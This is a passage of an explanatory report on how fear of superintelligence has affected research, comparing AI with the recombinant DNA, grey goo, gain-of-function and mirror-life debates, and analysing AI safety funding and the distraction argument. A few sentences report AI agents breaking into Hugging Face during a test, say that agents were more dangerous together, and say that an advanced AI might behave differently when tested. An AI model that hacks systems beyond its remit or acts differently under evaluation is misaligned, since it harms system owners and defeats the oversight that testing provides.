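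They replaced the moratorium with graded containment, which required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the idea into rules in June 1976. Physical precautions ranged from good practice at an open bench to sealed laboratories with filtered air. Biological precautions relied on weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. For one class of experiments, the rules required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to maintain the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions, and a laboratory could test whether its strain met that standard.

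NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as evidence grew that the usual laboratory strains survived poorly outside the lab and that inserted genes did not make them dangerous. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary care, and in 1982 regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. The moratorium had held up the most worrying experiments for about seven months before Asilomar, and the first rules slowed others for a few years, which were small delays for a technology that nobody yet understood.

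No epidemic followed, but that alone is weak evidence of whether the precautions were necessary. Suppose that someone in 1975 thought it equally likely that gene splicing was harmless or that, without safeguards, it had a 10% chance of causing an epidemic within fifty years. Fifty years without safeguards or an epidemic should lower the probability of the second possibility only from 50% to about 47%. If safeguards had cut the chance of an epidemic to 1%, fifty years without one should lower it only to 49.7%.

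Laboratories' work after NIH relaxed the rules is much better evidence. If they ran a million experiments with few precautions and none caused an outbreak, the rule of thumb for drug trials implies a rate below about three outbreaks per million experiments. The early fear of ordinary gene splicing therefore looks exaggerated. This work is weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which still require strict containment.

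### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that tiny machines could one day build almost anything by placing molecules one at a time, which he called molecular manufacturing. He also warned that self-copying machines might get out of control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". If energy and materials never ran short, a machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would become about 68 billion machines in ten hours, after 36 doublings.

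Most of the scientists who later worked in nanotechnology instead made materials with features between one and 100 nanometres across. The two visions clashed in 2003 at congressional hearings on funding, according to Risk Management Magazine's *Nanotech's Troubled Past* (2013). By then the software entrepreneur Bill Joy and the novelist Michael Crichton had made the nightmare version famous.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist and leading advocate of the federal research programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, said that Drexler's machines were impossible. He argued that mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too fat to work in such a small space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the ribosomes in living cells already assemble proteins from instructions. Smalley answered that biological machinery works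 in water and can't make most of the materials Drexler wanted. He also accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children, which makes it hard to separate his scientific objection from his complaint about fear.

Whether fear kept molecular manufacturing out of the NNI is disputed. An article on Nanotechnology Now that supports Drexler's programme says the NNI excluded it to distance the field from fears that might threaten funding. The New Atlantis reports that no federal money went to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006. But the lack of grants doesn't show that fear was the reason, because a funder who accepted Smalley's chemical objections would also have refused them. Drexler himself, in an open letter to the president, blamed interest in more popular topics for diverting resources into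 short-term work.

Events after 2004 also suggest that fear was not the main obstacle. That year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator required. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called his own scenario "an obsolete distraction" from the serious concerns about advanced nanotechnology. If fear of grey goo had been the only obstacle, funding should have followed. Yet GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics still paid the idea little explicit attention, although they were working on techniques that might lead to it. The stigma may have outlasted the scenario, but fear probably only gave the NNI's leaders an extra reason to avoid a programme that many chemists already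 thought hopeless.

The NNI did eventually spend tens of millions of dollars a year on environmental and health research. This research addressed a different worry, that tiny particles in products already on sale might damage people's lungs or build up in rivers. Toxicologists could test for those effects in cells and animals, but nobody had a self-replicating machine to test. There is no sign that the toxicity research took money from molecular manufacturing, which had no federal budget.

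If molecular manufacturing was possible after all, the world may have lost very large benefits by neglecting it. Nobody knows, because nobody ran the experiments. The benefits lost when a line of research closes are as hard to see as a disaster that precautions prevented.

### Gain-of-function virology

In gain-of-function research, virologists alter a virus to find out whether it could become more dangerous. In 2011 two teams produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Other scientists feared that such a virus would escape, or that someone would copy the method. After accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing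 the riskiest proposals one by one.

The government has kept changing the rules since then. It issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement. The White House missed its own deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy appeared on 28 July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one considers what the research could lead to. The policy bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function work, which it defines by seven outcomes. These include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct agent (Clemson University, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*,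 2026).

Scientists still disagree about whether these restrictions make anyone safer. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*, a society of microbiologists warns that the restrictions could make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. The same experiment can reveal which mutations public health officials should watch for and create a virus that has them. Scientists also have no agreed record to settle the question, because investigators have not established where the virus that causes covid-19 came from. Suspicion that it leaked from a laboratory did much to revive demands for tighter rules.

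AI safety research faces a similar problem, because evaluators who want to know whether a model can break into computers have to let it try. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking such a test. A ban on funding these tests would remove one source of accidents, but also the best way to learn what the models can do. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the 2026 policy sets up a group of federal agencies to monitor research that combines AI and biology but does not ban it.

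### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. In February 2019, about 30 biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and they settled on making a mirror bacterium. That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

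Chemists had warned as early as 1992 that ordinary life would have no defence against such organisms. But John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the 2019 meeting, told Ornes that "there was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". Around the same time, Open Philanthropy was paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including this one. In 2022 Esvelt took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman, also hoping Esvelt was wrong, raised the concerns with ecologists and immunologists, but none of them could find a mistake.

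By early 2024, a growing group of scientists was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he considered how the body detects invaders before it makes antibodies. The cells that do this use receptors with a handedness of their own, so they might miss mirror cells, and an infected body might never start making antibodies.

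In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria could evade many immune defences, resist the viruses that normally kill bacteria, and live on nutrients that have no handedness. Some of the 38 scientists had long hoped to make such bacteria themselves. They considered making the bacteria dependent on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, the modern version of the 1976 precautions, but rejected this safeguard because anyone with a working mirror cell could remove it fairly easily. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, but they wanted no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

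Funders responded quickly, though unevenly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not finance work towards a mirror organism. Renaissance Philanthropy published its refusal in November 2025. Britain's main public research funder did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, but Ireland found none in place in February 2026. No group is known to be trying to build a mirror cell. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) estimates that building one would take more than ten years, and that a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion might shorten this. The 2019 grant was less than 1% of $500 million, so refusals by large funders are a serious obstacle.

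The danger from mirror life remains unproven. In BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, puts mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. In *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' summary of a September 2025 workshop, participants said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking. Scientists can gather some of this evidence safely by testing how immune cells and antibiotics act on mirror molecules, without making a mirror organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants for such experiments, so fear of mirror life has led to new research as well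 as stopping some.

Glass and his colleagues changed their minds far more than the participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, whose views mostly stayed the same. One likely reason is that the biologists could check each step of the argument against what immunologists and ecologists already knew, while nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligent systems. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because scientists who examined the argument that mirror life is dangerous and rejected it would not have signed the paper.

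It is too early to judge the fear of mirror life in hindsight, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts its possible creation ten to 30 years away. So far the precaution has held back little useful work, because chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria. More would be lost if funders also refused to support mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins. Kate Adamala, who shared the 2019 grant, would stop short of mirror ribosomes because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly simple. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, sees a large gap between a ribosome and an organism, and wants to use the ribosomes to produce medicines. Banning only the final step would restrict research the least, but it would leave no margin for error if the first mirror cell proved disastrous.

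### Where the comparisons with AI break down

In most of these cases, public agencies and foundations could stop research by refusing to pay for it. The biologists who observed the 1974 moratorium worked mainly in universities, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* describes interest in mirror bacteria as "currently academic". Frontier AI companies, however, get their money from investors and customers, so a research council that refused to fund more capable AI would change what some professors did but barely slow the companies.

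The dangerous product is also easier to give up in biology. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the mirror-life warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. In AI, customers want systems that can write software or carry out research without supervision, and that same ability worries safety researchers. Drexler could reasonably say that nobody had an incentive to build a runaway replicator, but AI companies have a strong incentive to build agents that act on their own. Drexler's machines also never got beyond the design stage, which makes molecular manufacturing a poor precedent for a feared technology that keeps improving.

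An agreement on AI might be easier in one respect, because fewer organisations would have to keep it. Field and his colleagues counted only five frontier AI companies, far fewer than the laboratories that had to observe the 1974 moratorium. But the biologists depended on the same grants and journals, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. AI companies are commercial rivals and can profit from a result they keep secret. Other developers also release models that anyone can download and modify, so an agreement among the five would not cover everyone for long.

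AI also has no agreed containment standard. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, but each company writes its own rules and decides when a model requires stricter ones. The 1976 rules included a number that a laboratory could check, and NIH could start strict and loosen the rules as results came in. That approach worked partly because a weakened bacterium does not change its behavior when it is being tested, as an advanced AI system might. Testing AI systems individually can also miss risks, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were more dangerous together than anyone would have expected from testing each one alone. Until researchers can measure how well an AI system is contained, a regulator who wanted to copy Asilomar would not know how strict to be at the start or when it was safe to loosen the rules.

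## Has the fear moved research money?

Donors who fear superintelligence have mostly paid for more research, in the hope of making advanced AI safe, whereas funders who feared mirror bacteria refused to pay for their creation. The AI donors' first large programme gave out about $7 million in 2015, and in 2025 the main funders gave more than half a billion dollars. This is a lot of money for a small field, but very little compared with what companies spend on building AI. Whether it has distorted research depends on what the donors and their grantees would otherwise have done, which is much harder to find out than the size of the donations.

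### What Elon Musk's $10 million bought

When Musk promised $10 million in January 2015, CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical research on AI and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. By July the organisers had chosen 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. They planned to give these projects about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy and keep $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

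The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said it would allow his institute to become the largest in the world working on the prospect of machines smarter than people. A few other projects were also plainly about superintelligence. MIRI received money to study how to keep a superintelligent system's goals in line with human interests, and Seth Baum planned to model the steps by which people might build one.

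Many of the grants had more ordinary aims, and a good deal of the money funded research that would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Thomas Dietterich wanted AI systems to behave cautiously in situations their designers had not foreseen. Stefano Ermon wanted to rule out unexpected failures in systems such as self-driving cars. Michael Webb studied AI's economic effects, and Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for work on the future of jobs, a subject Andrew Ng wanted policymakers to take more seriously. About $200,000 paid for two training programmes in "rationality", which are hard to classify as AI research.

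Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because it thought the good proposals would cost more than the $6 million Musk had made available for the round. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy said it thought the extra projects were very unlikely to have won money from this programme without its grant, but fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere. In those cases the grant freed another funder's money for other research, rather than drawing money away from it. Francesca Rossi, one of the winners, said the programme filled a gap in international funding. She had an interest in praising it, but Open Philanthropy also described it as the first set of grants explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

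The rules of the competition also affected which research was funded. The organisers advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models.

### The sums in 2025 and 2026

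Manifund, a website where donors can fund public proposals, keeps a list of the main funders of AI safety. The figures in the table below come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
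| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

Many of these figures are Manifund's best guesses, and some of the money appears twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 column also includes planned spending. Coefficient Giving says it is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks, which may include risks other than AI. Its public database listed about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026 by mid-October, and Manifund knows of three more worth at least $240 million in total, including $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes AI's effects on young people,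 but by November it had not published a list of recipients.

If Coefficient gave only the $527 million that can be traced and the OpenAI Foundation only $130 million, the 2026 total would fall to about $1.26 billion, still more than twice the 2025 total. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, as well as computing power that Nvidia has promised to British research over five years and values at $250 million.

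Several of these commitments came at about the time of the September 2026 warnings. On 9 September Coefficient invited people to found new safety organisations, with funding that could exceed $200 million for a single one. Five days later the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, and Nvidia made its promise in October. The timing is weak evidence that the warnings prompted the commitments, because Beckers had been funding the field since 2023 and few institutions plan grants of this size in a fortnight. The biggest funder had made AI risk a priority in March 2015, so its giving seems to result more from a long-held estimate of the risk than from sudden alarm.

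### Public money

In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. Over £27 million went to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, several charities, and public bodies such as Britain's main research funder. Manifund could find no breakdown of who paid what, so it is unclear how much came from British taxpayers. The government said a second round would open in the summer, but the institute later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

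American public money is just as hard to classify. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) put $10.9 million into 11 projects on "safe learning-enabled systems". Most concern machines such as self-driving cars, robots and power grids, and one team also hoped to prevent bias and discrimination. Yet Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for this programme as part of its own work on risks from advanced AI. An estimate of the money moved by fear of superintelligence could therefore include $10.9 million, $5 million or nothing from this programme. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived.

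In 2026 NSF and DARPA, the American military's research agency, are funding university work on how to interpret, control and harden AI systems. Awards in the programme's second cycle are worth about $1.5 million for one year. These topics are central for people who worry about superintelligence, but NSF's *AI Forge* justifies the programme on national security grounds. A government can evidently fund much of the same research without fearing superintelligence.

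### How large is this beside the rest of AI?

*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centres. At that rate, Nvidia's customers spend as much in a day and a half as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

Safety grants are a tiny part of the money in AI, but most spending on chips isn't research spending, so a single public research project is a closer comparison. NSF has put $75 million into open AI models for science, and Nvidia has added $77 million. Together that is about 14 times what NSF announced for all 11 projects on safe systems.

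Safety's share of AI papers is another measure, though it depends heavily on what counts as safety and which papers go into the total. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), put the share at about 2% in data that ran to 2023. Newer ETO figures suggest it is slightly higher. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles over the same years, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in all. Safety's share would then be just under 3%. Even this includes a good deal of research on present harms, since ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* names algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the topics it found.

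Safety is much more prominent at the top machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds that safety's share of accepted papers at three of them rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Both counts used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, and both defined safety more narrowly than ETO did.

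Few of these papers are directly about a machine escaping control. Silva found that 72% of the safety papers dealt with interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to follow instructions and values. Only 28 of 2,182 were about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva concludes that the field hardly studies the catastrophes it warns about. That is too strict, because better interpretability might reveal hidden goals in a future system. But the same research helps companies improve today's chatbots, so its growth isn't good evidence of fear.

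The donors did not directly pay for most of it either. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also searched the papers for links to known safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, but only 150 of the 954 examined from 2026 did. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, which would raise the 2026 figure from 16% to no more than about 18%. The sample of conference papers also excludes the reports and blog posts in which safety organisations publish much of their work. Still, more than four in five of the 2026 papers came from researchers with no visible tie to the donors. Some may have chosen the subject because donors had made it respectable, but others probably chose it because chatbots had become important and often misbehaved.

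### Did the money come out of other research?

As part of a wider argument that superintelligence distracts from present harms, critics complain that fear of it has drawn money away from other research. This is correct only if research on fraud or bias received less because safety research received more, an effect economists call crowding out. It is wrong if the safety funding simply added to the total.

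This seems doubtful for the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, which supports AI safety as one of about a dozen causes. It directed over $1 billion to all of them in 2025, up to two-fifths of it for AI. If Coefficient had lost interest in AI, the money might have gone to malaria or farm animals rather than to studies of biased hiring software. People who care about global health could reasonably complain about that. But Coefficient made its largest grant ever to the Against Malaria Foundation in August 2026, so malaria funding does not appear to have fallen in absolute terms.

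A small Packard Foundation grant comes closer to what the critics describe. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page records $150,000 in 2026 for international meetings of scientists on AI risk. The money came from a budget for "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance" and might otherwise have paid for work on surveillance or discrimination. But the page doesn't show what else the foundation considered, and one grant this small can't support a claim about the whole field.

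Crowding out is more likely in public research budgets, because a research council usually has a fixed amount to spend each year. The British agencies that paid into the Alignment Project could have spent the same money on other research. NSF's case is more mixed, because Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million that NSF would not otherwise have had. If all of that went into the 11 awards, NSF itself contributed $5.9 million, so at most that much came out of other American science.

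Paper counts offer a rough check on whether research into present harms has shrunk. In Silva's sample, the number of papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Their share of all papers stayed between about 5% and 7%. But at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, which are the most prestigious, their share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, while the share of safety papers had risen to 6.4%.

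This is only partly reassuring, because an ethics paper can cost far more than a safety paper. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. About 10% of Silva's ethics papers used studies of people, compared with 1% of the safety papers. If a funder moved $300,000 from one such study to computational safety papers at $1,000 each, the count could lose one ethics paper and gain 300 safety papers. A serious cut to the most expensive research on present harms might therefore barely change the number of ethics papers.

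Even a little crowding out could matter a great deal to a small field. If a tenth of the roughly $570 million given in 2025 would otherwise have paid for research on present harms, that research lost $57 million, which could have kept many university groups going for years. Safety grants are unlikely to make up the loss indirectly. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) examined 6,442 papers on safety and ethics and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one community or the other.

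New money can also change a field's direction without replacing any old money. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) compared public and philanthropic support for CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Government agencies spread their grants widely, while philanthropists concentrated on particular developments of the technology. The philanthropists' money added to public funding, but the study suggests it may have changed the direction of publicly funded research as well as helping it. Safety donors could have a similar effect on AI research, for instance if universities hired staff and bought equipment for topics the donors liked.

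### A small field with a few donors

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025 and expects to supply 54% in 2026. Although the table lists 13 funders, the money is about as concentrated as if it came from two equal-sized funders in 2025 and three in 2026. Economists calculate this equivalent number by squaring each funder's share, adding the results, and dividing one by the sum.

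Those 13 are also less independent than they look. Coefficient gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz also funded $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round. The fund's original donor, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, funded the other $34 million. A researcher whom one of these two organizations turns down may therefore still get Moskovitz's money through the other.

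*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, up from 400 in 2022. Coefficient has 43 staff on its AI grant teams, and it usually looks for projects itself rather than waiting for applications. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals. This makes it hard for someone outside the donors' networks to have a proposal considered. It can also reinforce the donors' mistakes, because researchers who want to stay employed have reason to propose what a few dozen people already believe in.

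In 2015, Open Philanthropy disclosed that MIRI's director shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, its partner organisation, and that a GiveWell analyst who took part in the decision had worked at Bostrom's institute. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, helped review the first-round applications as an adviser. These connections don't show that anyone chose badly, since in a field so new, the people who understood a proposal were likely to know its author. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a more recent study by Ahmed and colleagues that raised similar worries. They observed the field's forums and prize competitions and found that close-knit networks gave the community influence but also created a risk that its members would all think alike.

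Much of the donors' wealth also depends on the companies whose products they want to make safe. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI, and asks what would happen to the field if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. This dependence may grow. Stan (2026) wrote in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that a further $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. That is more than 20 times the total in Manifund's table for 2026, so it is safer not to count on it. Anthropic has since gone public. KQED reports, in *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, though not all of this will go to AI safety.

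A researcher who showed that a company's models were dangerous could therefore lower the value of the shares that pay for the research. Some funders have tried to avoid this conflict of interest. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient invests in AI companies, it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to avoid having a stake in companies its policy grants might affect. These rules can't protect a field from a crash that makes all its donors poorer at once.

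Research on present harms has had a similar problem. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) found that 58% of the AI ethics academics it examined were looking to large technology companies for money. It argued that the companies could influence research without meaning to, because applicants would adapt their proposals to the companies' idea of ethics. The same reasoning applies to safety researchers and their donors, so if dependence on a few rich funders discredits one field, it also counts against the other.

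Defenders of the donors can reply that new fields often begin this way, because established funders wait until a subject has journals, professors and results. The history of AI safety partly supports this. In 2023 four people at Manifund's regranting programme gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. It later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient, its largest grant in AI safety, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Some established organisations have also found several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters of FAR.AI, a research group, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by frontier AI companies.

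However, the defence gets weaker as the field gets older. Eleven years after Musk's gift, small funders can help a project start, but it usually still needs Coefficient's money to grow. A new field can also draw on broad public support alongside philanthropy, as CRISPR research did. Most safety papers now come from outside the donors' circle, so the research has spread much further than the grant money.

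### What the grant records leave out

Manifund's grant database, Trace, covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants by November 2026. It helps show who paid whom, but is less useful for testing whether safety funding displaced other research. Manifund warns on its *Trace* page that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses. It adds in *Announcing Trace* that it has not tried to cover other causes comprehensively. Missing records could therefore easily make it look as if grants for research on bias or fraud fell as safety grants rose, even if they did not.

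A proper test would need yearly budgets showing how much the research councils, foundations and companies that fund safety research spend on research into present harms. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) matched about 49,800 AI papers to their funders, but still concluded that researchers need to study how public and private funding affect each other. Records of safety funding also have large gaps, since Coefficient's public database omitted even its $160 million grant to Resolution.

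The most useful missing records may be those of rejected applicants. About 260 applicants to Musk's programme got nothing. Open Philanthropy's extra money paid for projects that would otherwise have just missed out, so a researcher could compare these with the projects that were still rejected and see how many of the rejected ones found other money, and for what. If most rejected applicants did the same work anyway, the donors changed little. But Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected proposals, so outsiders can follow only the funded projects.

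## Does attention to superintelligence distract from present harms?

Fear of superintelligence might take attention, as well as money, away from research on present harms. Legislatures have limited time for hearings, and most people can worry about only a few things at a time. According to the distraction argument, warnings of extinction use up this attention, leaving less for fraud, bias and loss of privacy. The argument is about how people react to the warnings, so whether it is right doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is dangerous or can ever be built.

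### The argument at its strongest

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 2,000 people signed it within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied that the letter addressed none of the harm that AI companies were already doing. They named the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces old prejudices, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", because it shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. This kind of distraction is subtler than lost time, because a senator focused on how to control a machine may never ask who should pay for the damage its maker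 has done.

In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. According to Swoboda and colleagues, it complained that doomsday talk encourages nations to race one another and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. The philosopher Huw Price replied with a rule from risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) offers that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. Price's rule is a good reply to people who think extinction is too unlikely to discuss, but it doesn't show that the discussion takes nothing away from work on present harms. Price accepts that time and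 money are finite, and he recommends studying short-term and long-term risks together.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (three Montreal researchers and a Google vice president), gives the fullest account of how distraction might work. They point out that governments can pass only so many laws each year and that academics cannot study every risk at once. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to focus on one subject. If reducing the risk of extinction from AI becomes a "global priority", as the Center for AI Safety's statement proposed, other problems must get less priority. Likewise, they argue, the world spends little on deflecting asteroids because a large effort would take resources from more pressing problems such as climate change. They want some research on existential risk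 to continue, and object only to ranking the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

Richards and his co-authors also think that prioritizing existential risk may make known harms harder to fix, while prioritizing known harms does not make extinction harder to prevent. By their own reasoning, this asymmetry is doubtful. A legislature with limited time that spends a month on facial recognition cannot spend that month on AI-designed weapons. The asymmetry holds only if solving today's problems would also remove most of the later danger. That is easier to believe for someone who, like them, considers extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely.

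AlgorithmWatch is a European group that investigates the social effects of automated systems. In its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) grant that work on present and future risks could in theory help each other. But they think this fails in practice because of longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of actions should dominate decisions. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations gives a number that no present injustice can match. Rights count for even less in this calculation, because a violation of human dignity is hard to express as a number of lives. Loi and his co-authors conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other".

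This is a fair criticism of one way of reasoning, but many people who worry about superintelligence do not reason that way. Jones's main calculation counted only people alive today, and Coefficient Giving funds malaria prevention as well as AI safety. Loi and colleagues make a better argument to people who care only about extinction. They argue that human rights violations can weaken democracies, which may then be unable to coordinate against a catastrophe. They suspect that longtermists neglect this danger because its chain of causes is long and hard to model.

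Their main example of influence is from the US Senate, where a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's forums on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The example shows that a donor worried about extinction can place someone close to a person who sets an agenda. Showing that this distracted from present harms would also require finding out what Katz advised and which subjects the forums dropped or shortened as a result.

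### Do the warnings have the effects that critics describe?

Swoboda and his co-authors rebuilt the distraction argument from two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives come to dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
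- politicians concentrate their proposals on AI that may exist later.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a good reason to check how the authors chose their examples, though it doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

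Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and his co-authors think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. It attracted investors and also made more people worry about where AI was heading. They add that new investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. Executives were prominent among the signatories of the extinction statement, but so were academics and politicians. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks, which suggests that executives' power comes from money. Swoboda and his co-authors accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they attribute such lobbying to commercial interest.

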